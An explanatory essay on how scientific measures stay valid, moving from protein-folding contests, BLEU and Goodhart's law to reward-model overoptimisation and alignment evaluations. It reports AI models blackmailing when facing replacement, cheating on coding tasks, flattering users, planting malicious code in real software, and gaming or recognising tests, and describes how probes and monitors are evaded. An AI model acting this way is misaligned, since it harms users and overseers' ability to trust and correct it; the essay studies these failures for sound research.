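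Two years later AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models were below 60. The assessors, who still knew the team only as group 427, were suspicious. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow".

Lupas's laboratory could check, because it had X-ray data on a protein from a single-celled microbe but had failed for almost a decade to work out the protein's structure. A good enough approximate model would let the researchers interpret the data. AlphaFold 2's model was good enough, while the other teams' models were poor starting points. Nobody had known the structure beforehand, so group 427 could not have looked it up.

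Protein structure prediction is the clearest case of a field trusting a metric long before AI could do the task. Contestants had used GDT-TS for 22 years when AlphaFold 2 came close to the maximum score, so scientists argued afterwards about what the result meant for biology rather than whether it was real. Besides the contest, AlphaFold 2 needed the huge collection of protein structures that experimenters had built up over decades.

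### Harder questions for better models

A test stops being informative once everyone scores well on it. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores for single proteins hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, probably because most models already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. In a few cases, experimenters can now use the models to correct small mistakes in their own structures.

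The organisers have moved on to unsolved problems. In 2022 predictions of how several proteins fit together improved enormously. In 2024 contestants did badly on RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, unless they had a similar known structure to copy. They did better at predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, but poorly at predicting how strongly. Specialists usually count a predicted attachment as a success if it is within 2.5 ångströms of the molecule's true position, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing what to make next would want an error closer to 1. About half the predictions from AlphaFold 3, AlphaFold 2's successor, meet that stricter standard.

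For the 2026 round, CASP asked laboratories for proteins that AlphaFold 3 struggles with. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputer centre in Tianjin took several first places, including one for antibodies and similar immune proteins bound to their targets. A first place means that the team's predictions were better than its rivals', but they could still differ greatly from the experimental structures.

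Some of the new problems have less definite answers, because many proteins and RNA molecules switch between several shapes and an experiment may catch only some of them. A prediction that matches none of the observed shapes could be wrong, or it could be a real shape that nobody has seen. Biologists have a trusted score for a single folded protein but are still working out how to score one that moves. In one 2024 challenge, contestants predicted the range of positions taken by a flexible link in a protein, and the assessors checked the predictions against two kinds of experiment. The predictions that best fitted one kind ranked poorly on the other, and none of the 35 entries came close to matching both.

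### Speech and translation

Researchers in speech recognition adopted shared tests before the protein contest began. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded competing groups whose systems all had to transcribe the same unseen recordings. The usual metric was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. This measure is crude because it counts every error equally, even dropping the "not" from "do not operate". But careful listeners mostly agree on what someone said, so the systems' output could be compared with a correct transcript.

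Translators have no single correct answer. Human judges can rate translations, but in the 1990s this was too slow and expensive for someone who wanted to test a small change to a program every day. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, which compares a program's output with translations by people. It finds the share of the program's single words that also appear in a human translation, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. With those shares written as p₁ to p₄,

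BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The length penalty stops a program from scoring well by translating only the few words it is sure of.

Suppose the human translation is "The minister refused to answer questions after the meeting", and a program produces "The minister agreed to answer questions after the meeting". The shares of the program's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the human translation are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, which gives a BLEU score of 0.66 for a sentence with the opposite meaning. A second program produces "After the meeting, the minister would not take questions", which is a good translation but scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the human one. The example is a little unfair, because Papineni's team meant BLEU for averages over many sentences, preferably with several human translations of each.

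Used that way, BLEU helped a great deal. Programs in the early 2000s often produced garbled text, and the ones that shared more phrases with a human translation were usually better. Researchers could try an idea and have a score within minutes. BLEU was less reliable for comparing programs of different kinds, or good ones with each other. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn pointed to an official test of Arabic translation in which the entry human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. People had edited that entry's English, which made it read better without necessarily bringing it closer to the reference wording. By 2022 the organisers of a yearly contest between translation metrics were telling researchers to stop using BLEU, because newer metrics agreed better with human judges.

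BLEU's inventors found that its scores agreed with human judgement, but they could only check this on the translation programs of the time. An HIV surrogate validated on one class of drugs might likewise fail on another. The organisers of the translation contests kept paying people to read the output, so they noticed when BLEU's scores stopped agreeing with human judgement.

### What makes a blind test work

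In a blind contest, the answers must stay secret until the predictions are in. Laboratories that supply proteins to CASP can't publish papers, preprints or conference material about them until the modelling phase is over. Because this secrecy is temporary, CASP's organisers need new proteins for every round, and have gathered about 1,300 so far. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang describes a recent benchmark that gave general-purpose AI models the conditions of early CASP rounds. The models beat the best automated methods of the time, but the answers have been public for decades, and many people suspect that the models had memorised them.

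The answers also have to become known eventually, and whoever scores the predictions against them should have nothing to gain from the result. Finley scored his own forecasts, whereas CASP's rules bar assessors from competing in the parts of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026).

Finally, a trivial strategy must not be able to earn a good score. In tornado forecasting, the trivial strategy was to predict "no tornado" every time. In the early protein contests, it was to copy the structure of the nearest known relative, which contestants found surprisingly hard to beat for several years.

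Alignment researchers can meet all these conditions when they plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it, as they do in auditing games. The conditions are much harder to meet for a flaw that nobody planted, because researchers may never learn the answer.

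## What happens to a measure once it is optimised

Contestants in a blind contest can't see the answers, but they know how the assessors will score their entries, so over the years they build whatever scores well. This did little harm in protein folding, because contestants got better scores by predicting structures more accurately. In other fields, measures that had been accurate for years became misleading soon after people began trying to improve their scores.

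### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s several central banks, including Britain's, tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Economists can count money in several ways, and each country tended to choose the count that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these counts had stopped tracking income reliably. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the problem seemed worst for the counts that governments had chosen as targets.

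At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence for it. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) said that a statistic that is accurate when people only observe it will become inaccurate when they use it for control. The magazine joked that Britain's main measure of the money supply would soon be reliable again, because the Chancellor had just set a target for it that nobody would take seriously.

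The psychologist Donald Campbell, who had devised the table of traits and methods with Fiske, made a similar claim about social statistics in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version. The more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic less accurate. The pressure also made the justice system worse, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed.

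School tests are a well-documented case. American states judge schools by their own tests, while a separate national test has much lower stakes. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared the two in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, after scores on the Texas state test had risen dramatically. Texas fourth-graders improved more than pupils elsewhere on the national mathematics test, but less than they did on the state test. In Chicago, mathematics scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations between 1993 and 2000, enough to lift an average pupil by 12 percentile points. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* reports that gains of this kind don't appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes. The economist Brian Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

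The typical gap is modest. Across 26 states from 2003 to 2005, two-year gains on state tests exceeded gains on the national test by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, or about three percentile points for an average pupil. Some of that gap may be real learning that the national test didn't cover. Researchers also disagreed about how much Texan pupils had learned. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, another team at Klein's institute had recently celebrated the state's gains on the national test.

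A good test can stop measuring what pupils know if they are taught the answers to its questions. Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 facts and a pupil knows 600 of them. On a test of 50 facts chosen at random, she should get about 30 right, or 60%, which is a fair estimate of what she knows. If her teacher finds out which 50 facts are on the test and drills the 20 she doesn't know, her score rises to 100%, although she now knows only 62% of the subject. Something like this happened in Texarkana around 1970, when contractors whose pay depended on pupils' score gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test.

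### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart gave no mechanism for his remark. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach picks basketball players by height alone, and could run into all four.

Height is an imperfect guide to skill, so a coach who picks the tallest applicant will usually get a player who is less skilled than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart, and think it is unavoidable with any inexact metric. The coach can lower her expectations, but if she knows only the applicants' heights, she will still pick the same player.

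*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Extra height may help a basketball player up to a point, but a person two and a half metres tall may have trouble running. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't carry over to the target. Platform shoes make players taller without making them better, and the arrhythmia drugs suppressed extra heartbeats without saving lives. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a developer who chooses a site for its wind and then builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

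*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. If applicants know the coach's rule, some will lie about their height. In a famous story that may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

### Picking the best of a thousand

The first of these mechanisms can occur without any change in the world or any dishonesty, and its effect is simple to calculate. Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate methods, and each one's score is its true value plus a measurement error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team picks the candidate with the highest score.

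The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, so the winner scores about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When both averages are zero, it is

expected true value = score × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error),

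where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the fraction is 1/2, so the winner is worth about 2.3. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the fraction is only 1/10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

The least accurate measure gives its winner the highest score, but that winner is worth less than the ones the other measures pick. Even so, the team does better than it would by picking at random, and searching more candidates still helps. With a million candidates and an error of 1, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. The gap between score and true value is larger than before, but the true value is also higher.

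That changes when extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, and searching harder can then make the result worse. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 as before, except that one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 100 points. With 100 candidates, there is about a 10% chance that any of them triggers the bug, and the winner is worth 1.6 on average. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, and the winner's average worth falls to about 1.0, because a candidate that wins through the bug is usually little better than a random one.

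*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a more general version. If the error follows a power law, its extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. When they are also more common than extreme values of the true goal, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so the higher of two top scores tends to belong to the worse candidate.

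### Optimising against a reward model

AI developers face this problem whenever they train a chatbot on human preferences. They can't pay people to judge every response, so they have people choose the better of two responses in a limited number of cases and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's scores. In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how this optimisation affects the quality that the reward model is supposed to predict.

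"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, to avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgements. It treated this model's scores, called the "gold" reward, as the truth. The study used them to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these, and optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to produce responses that the proxy scores highly.

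Either way, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward R with two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far optimisation has shifted the model's response probabilities from their starting values. The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. On the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

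The team found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results with up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

If the reward model's errors had been normally distributed and independent of true quality, they would have made the gains smaller but could not have made the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. They had seen this happen in other experiments. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial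 Goodhart, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. This warning matters more now that researchers have caught automated agents taking shortcuts.

The setup also leaves out the gap between the judgements people give and what they want. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learning from human feedback appeared to grasp a ball but did not.

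### What later experiments add

The same pattern appears in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 is used to judge quality.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. To measure how much extra data helps, they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in many of the tests, but under either formula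 the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. Their theory also implies that developers risk over-optimising if they let a model's distance from its starting point grow faster than log M.

More accurate reward models don't necessarily help, either. Some newer ones write out their reasoning before giving a score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which these models consistently beat models that gave only a score on validation tasks, which test how well a reward model judges existing responses. Once researchers optimised a language model against them, the advantage shrank and often reversed. A developer who chose between the two kinds by validation accuracy could therefore have picked the worse one to train against.

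Optimising a proxy reward can also make a model less accurate from early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning and tested it on 84 questions it had not seen. The model answered 42 correctly after 15 training steps, 37 after 30 and 28 after 45, while its proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only four wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became 86 words longer, with more citations and more legalese, so a lawyer skimming them might well have thought they were improving. These results come from one model and one badly chosen reward.

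Whether optimising an imperfect proxy does harm depends on whether its errors favour some kinds of response over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every response still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high would still pick out the heaviest of a thousand people. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. A language model can easily learn to apologise more, so an error like that can do a lot of damage even if few of the original responses contained an apology.

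### Measures that survive

Some measures have held up under years of heavy optimisation. One is perplexity, a measure of prediction error that language model researchers have long competed to lower. Marks admits in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that someone who wanted to game such metrics probably could. But pretraining researchers don't spend their time looking for tricky ways to lower perplexity, and they don't need a council of senior colleagues to decide which improvements are real.

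Marks doesn't explain why perplexity is so robust, but the earlier cases suggest two reasons. Researchers calculate it from text that people have already written, so a model can't improve its score by impressing or misleading a judge. It also rewards honest probabilities, as Brier's score does for weather forecasts.

A model also can't easily do well on perplexity without getting better at prediction in general. The test text is a small sample of an enormous range of writing, much as the 50 facts were a sample of 1,000. The text must stay out of the training data, though, or the model can memorise it and perplexity fails the way a school test does. New proteins in every round protected the protein contest from a similar problem.

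A reward model has much less protection, because its mistakes stay the same while the language model learns to exploit them. Developers can keep collecting comparisons on the language model's latest responses and retrain the reward model, which is a little like setting a new exam each year. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward, if α and β stayed constant and each round moved the model equally far. Retraining in rounds reduces the loss from extremal Goodhart but not from ordinary noise. The 2026 survey adds that the gains from retraining diminish with each round. Retraining also can't correct a mistake that the people making the comparisons share.

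Perplexity is a robust measure of how well a model predicts text, which is most of what architecture researchers want to know. Alignment researchers can't simply adopt it, because a model that gets better at predicting human writing also gets better at predicting lies and flattery.

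## The measures alignment research has now, tested against the historical cases

Perplexity can't distinguish an honest model from a deceitful one, so alignment researchers have built their own measures. In 2026 they rely mainly on benchmarks that each test for one kind of failure, audits in which one AI probes another, games in which auditors look for a planted flaw, and signals from inside the model. They also use narrower scores such as performance gap recovered, the share of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes.

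These measures are harder to get right than tests of ability. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that an ordinary evaluation tests what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation has to establish what it will do. Solving a hard equation once shows that a model can do it, but passing up one chance to cheat doesn't show that the model won't cheat another time.

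### Benchmarks for single failures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, tests whether language models lie. Researchers ask a model a factual question in several neutral ways, and if it keeps giving the same answer, they treat that answer as its belief. They also ask the question in a setting that gives the model a reason to answer differently. For example, a model that has said a diet pill doesn't work might have to answer customers on behalf of the company that sells it. The model's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is true.

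This procedure separates honesty from accuracy, which earlier benchmarks often mixed up. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues reduced many models' scores on general ability tests to one number per model, much as Spearman had inferred a single general factor from school marks. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with that number, including scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people are prone to answer with popular misconceptions. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

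Campbell and Fiske had found the same fault in the 1930s test of social intelligence. A safety score adds little if ability scores already predict it. The correlation doesn't make the safety benchmarks worthless, though, because a more knowledgeable model may really be safer in some respects. MASK does better, because the more capable models were more accurate on it but no more honest.

MASK can still miss a lying model, because a model that gave the same false answer to neutral and loaded questions would pass. Similarly, a job applicant who flatters herself consistently gets a reliable score.

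Many benchmarks have more basic faults. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were vague or disputed. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, readers can mistake chance for a real difference, especially on small tests. If one model gets 80% of 200 questions right and another gets 84%, the gap is about as large as chance alone would typically produce.

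### Automated auditing with Petri

A benchmark covers only the situations its makers wrote down. In automated auditing, an AI agent makes up the test as it goes along, so the test covers more situations. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025.

A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an office assistant that comes across evidence of fraud. The auditing agent then simulates everyone and everything the target model deals with. It writes the boss's messages, invents the contents of the files the model opens, and adapts to what the model does. Afterward, a second AI reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic says a researcher can test a new idea this way with only minutes of hands-on work.

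The first release came with results for 14 models on 111 of these descriptions. The models sometimes lied on their own initiative, undermined human oversight or helped people who wanted to do harm. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best alignment metric so far. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. Leike adds that fixed tests and users' impressions also showed improvement.

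The scores are hard to compare across models, though, because the auditor improvises and no two models get exactly the same conversation. Anthropic acknowledges in a set of audit case studies that differences in failure rates may partly reflect which setups its auditors happened to find. One model may look safer than another because the auditor didn't find the scenario in which it would have failed.

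The scores may also depend on which AI judges the transcripts. Researchers could check this by giving the same transcripts to judges from several companies, much as Regnault checked his thermometers. Judges that agreed could still be making the same mistakes, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

### Auditing games

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many faults there are to find. In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates, so their findings can be checked against a known answer.

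Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these quirks. The finished model also exploited quirks that it had encountered only in the documents, and it concealed its goal when people asked about it.

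Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

Four teams are too few for firm conclusions about which kind of access matters, and the training data may have made the game too easy. As Marks notes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, the documents more or less explain what the model is doing, so an auditor who finds one immediately understands most of it. A model that developed a bad goal by accident would probably leave no such document.

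AI auditors have done worse than the successful human teams. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI investigator given the same model identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigators.

Pooling attempts helps less than one might expect. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one in ten will succeed about 75% of the time. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to pick out the right report from ten that are mostly wrong.

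When Marks proposed success in these games as a measure of progress, this was the only high-quality model available for open-ended audits. Researchers had to improve their auditor on the same model they used to test it, which is like letting protein modellers practise on the contest's answers. Researchers who knew the answer could also reveal it by accident, just by nudging the auditor towards the right question, because once an auditor suspects that a model sabotages its successor's training, checking is fairly easy.

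*AuditBench* (2026) offers more variety, with 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that worked well when researchers tested them alone often failed to help an AI auditor. Models that had learned the hidden behaviour from documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. An auditor's success rate therefore depends as much on the choice of test models as on the auditor, and nobody knows which test models most resemble a model that has gone wrong by itself.

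Richard Ngo made a broader objection to Marks's proposal, arguing that the greatest scientific advances bring new concepts, which no existing score can compare with the old ones. He added that machine learning researchers' focus on improving numbers is part of why alignment is a problem at all. Marks replied that someone with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that others can't, as physicists did in 1945 when they built a bomb far more powerful for its weight than earlier physicists would have thought possible. This is a good argument for setting hard problems, but it doesn't show that finding planted flaws is the right one.

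### Signals from inside the model

Researchers can also look past a model's words to the calculations that produce them. At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, called activations. To build a lie detector, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and look for weights w₁ to wₙ that make the sum

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

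high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. Such a detector is called a linear probe.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, it flagged between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

Those figures are less reassuring when deception is rare, as tornadoes were in Finley's forecasts. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, a probe with this accuracy catches at least 95 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The researchers also trained the probe on deception they had staged, and a model that deceived people for its own reasons might have different activations.

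Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is much easier to read than activations. But it is becoming less informative as models become able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than UK AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that the limit for the models UK AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

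### Five questions for each measure

The older fields suggest five questions to ask of any metric. Does it give similar results when repeated? Do independent measures agree with it? Has anyone checked it against the final outcome? Is the answer hidden from those who take the test? Does the metric still work once people optimise for it?

| | Repeated runs agree | Independent measures agree | Checked against outcome | Answer hidden | Survives optimisation |
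|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks such as MASK | Probably, but few papers report the uncertainty | Mixed; some mostly track general ability | No | Partly; many questions are public | Doubtful |
| Automated auditing | Only as an average over many conversations | Yes in 2025, but the measures share weaknesses | Only through rare incidents | Often not; models suspect a test | Unknown; developers already use it to guide training |
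| Auditing games | Poorly, for AI auditors | Little evidence | Yes, for planted flaws | Yes, if organisers give no hints | Too new to judge |
| Linear probes | Yes, on the same text | Yes, on staged lies | No | Partly | Not against deliberate evasion |

None of the alignment measures gets a clear yes in every column, as the protein contest's GDT-TS score would. No two of them fall short in exactly the same columns, which is a reason to use several at once.

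The agreement Leike describes is real evidence, but the measures were not very independent of each other. Anthropic's fixed tests and its audits both put models in artificial situations, so a model that had learned to behave well in such situations would improve on both. Users' impressions come from outside the laboratory, but users mostly make everyday requests and would seldom notice a model that misbehaved only when the stakes were high. A probe of a model's activations is probably the most independent check on an audit, because a model can control its words more easily than its activations.

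Even so, activations can be manipulated. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. Some detectors went from catching 100% of harmful responses to catching none, and the inputs still drew harmful answers about 90% of the time. A developer who trained a model until a probe stopped raising alarms might likewise end up with a model that deceives people in a way the probe can't detect.

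Developers already use audits to decide how to change their training. In 2025 Anthropic's models sometimes used blackmail in tests where they faced replacement, and Leike's team wrote training material to stop such behaviour. He reports that its rate in tests fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. The models may have learned a general lesson, or they may have learned to recognise a certain kind of story, like the pupil whose teacher drilled her on the 20 test facts she didn't know. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

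The comparison of state and national school tests suggests a remedy. Outside researchers could write scenarios that developers never see or train on, and compare the gains on these with the gains on familiar scenarios. Much smaller gains on the unseen scenarios would be a sign that scores on the familiar ones were inflated. The researchers would have to replace their scenarios regularly, as CASP's organisers replace their proteins.

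### When the model suspects a test

A secret test scenario is less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter count from Anthropic's own audits. An AI investigator examined the model's internals during each conversation, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly those internals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored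 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

Neither figure shows whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about this. Alignment researchers could compare conversations in which a model suspects it is being tested with ones in which it doesn't, much as psychologists compared truthful answers with answers meant to impress an employer.

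If a model often suspects that it is being tested, an audit could reveal much less about its failure rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model behaves well in all 1,000 conversations of an audit. If all of them are informative, its true failure rate in such situations is very probably below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, and may have behaved better as a result, only the other 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. With no failures in 40 conversations, the true rate could easily be as high as 7%.

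Leike replies that awareness of being tested explained little of the improvement in 2025. While training Opus 4.5, his team found a set of training data that was causing much of the model's awareness, and removed it. The final model was less aware and less misaligned. If Anthropic's models had been improving mainly by spotting tests, a model that spotted fewer of them should have looked worse. The team also estimated awareness's effect using white-box methods, which draw on a model's internals, and concluded that it was minor compared with the progress they had made.

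This is a good argument about those models, but removing the data was one of many changes between versions, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models. Low awareness of being tested is also hard to establish. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. But when the researchers asked, both models could tell tests from real use, so a model may notice a test without mentioning it. By Anthropic's own count, its newer models have become more aware again.

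One response is to make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's Dish, an addition to Petri, runs audits with the instructions and software a model would have in real use. This may work for a while, but a more capable model may notice smaller discrepancies. Some dangerous situations, such as a chance to take over a company's computers, are also hard to fake convincingly.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of cybersecurity skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies'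 models did similar things.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real. This seems right, but good behaviour in an audit is reassuring only if the model would have behaved the same way outside it.

### An outcome nobody can safely observe

Incidents like this are the closest equivalent in alignment research to the deaths in a heart trial. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put a dangerous AI system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does, so researchers study proxies such as honesty tests, models deliberately built with flaws, and probes.

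Smaller failures do happen in the open, and researchers can learn from them. After finding four incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' real computer systems, Anthropic searched its records for more. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. All four had happened in security exercises built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left it online.

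Marks suggests testing auditors on failures discovered after release. For example, researchers could test whether an auditor would have discovered beforehand that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, or that one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. This would be a first step towards what medical statisticians do when they compare a surrogate with deaths across many trials. It would also avoid relying entirely on planted flaws, which Marks thinks would be "pretty scary".

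Such a comparison can show whether audits predict the failures that people notice, but not the ones that a model hides well, because those never enter the record. An audit that predicts flattery also may not predict an attempt to escape human control, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may not work for another. And companies release only a few major models each year, many of them built in similar ways, so evidence accumulates more slowly than in a trial of 1,500 patients.

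Without the outcome, developers have to combine many proxies into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment can be wrong even if every study is sound, because studies that share an assumption can all mislead if that assumption is false.

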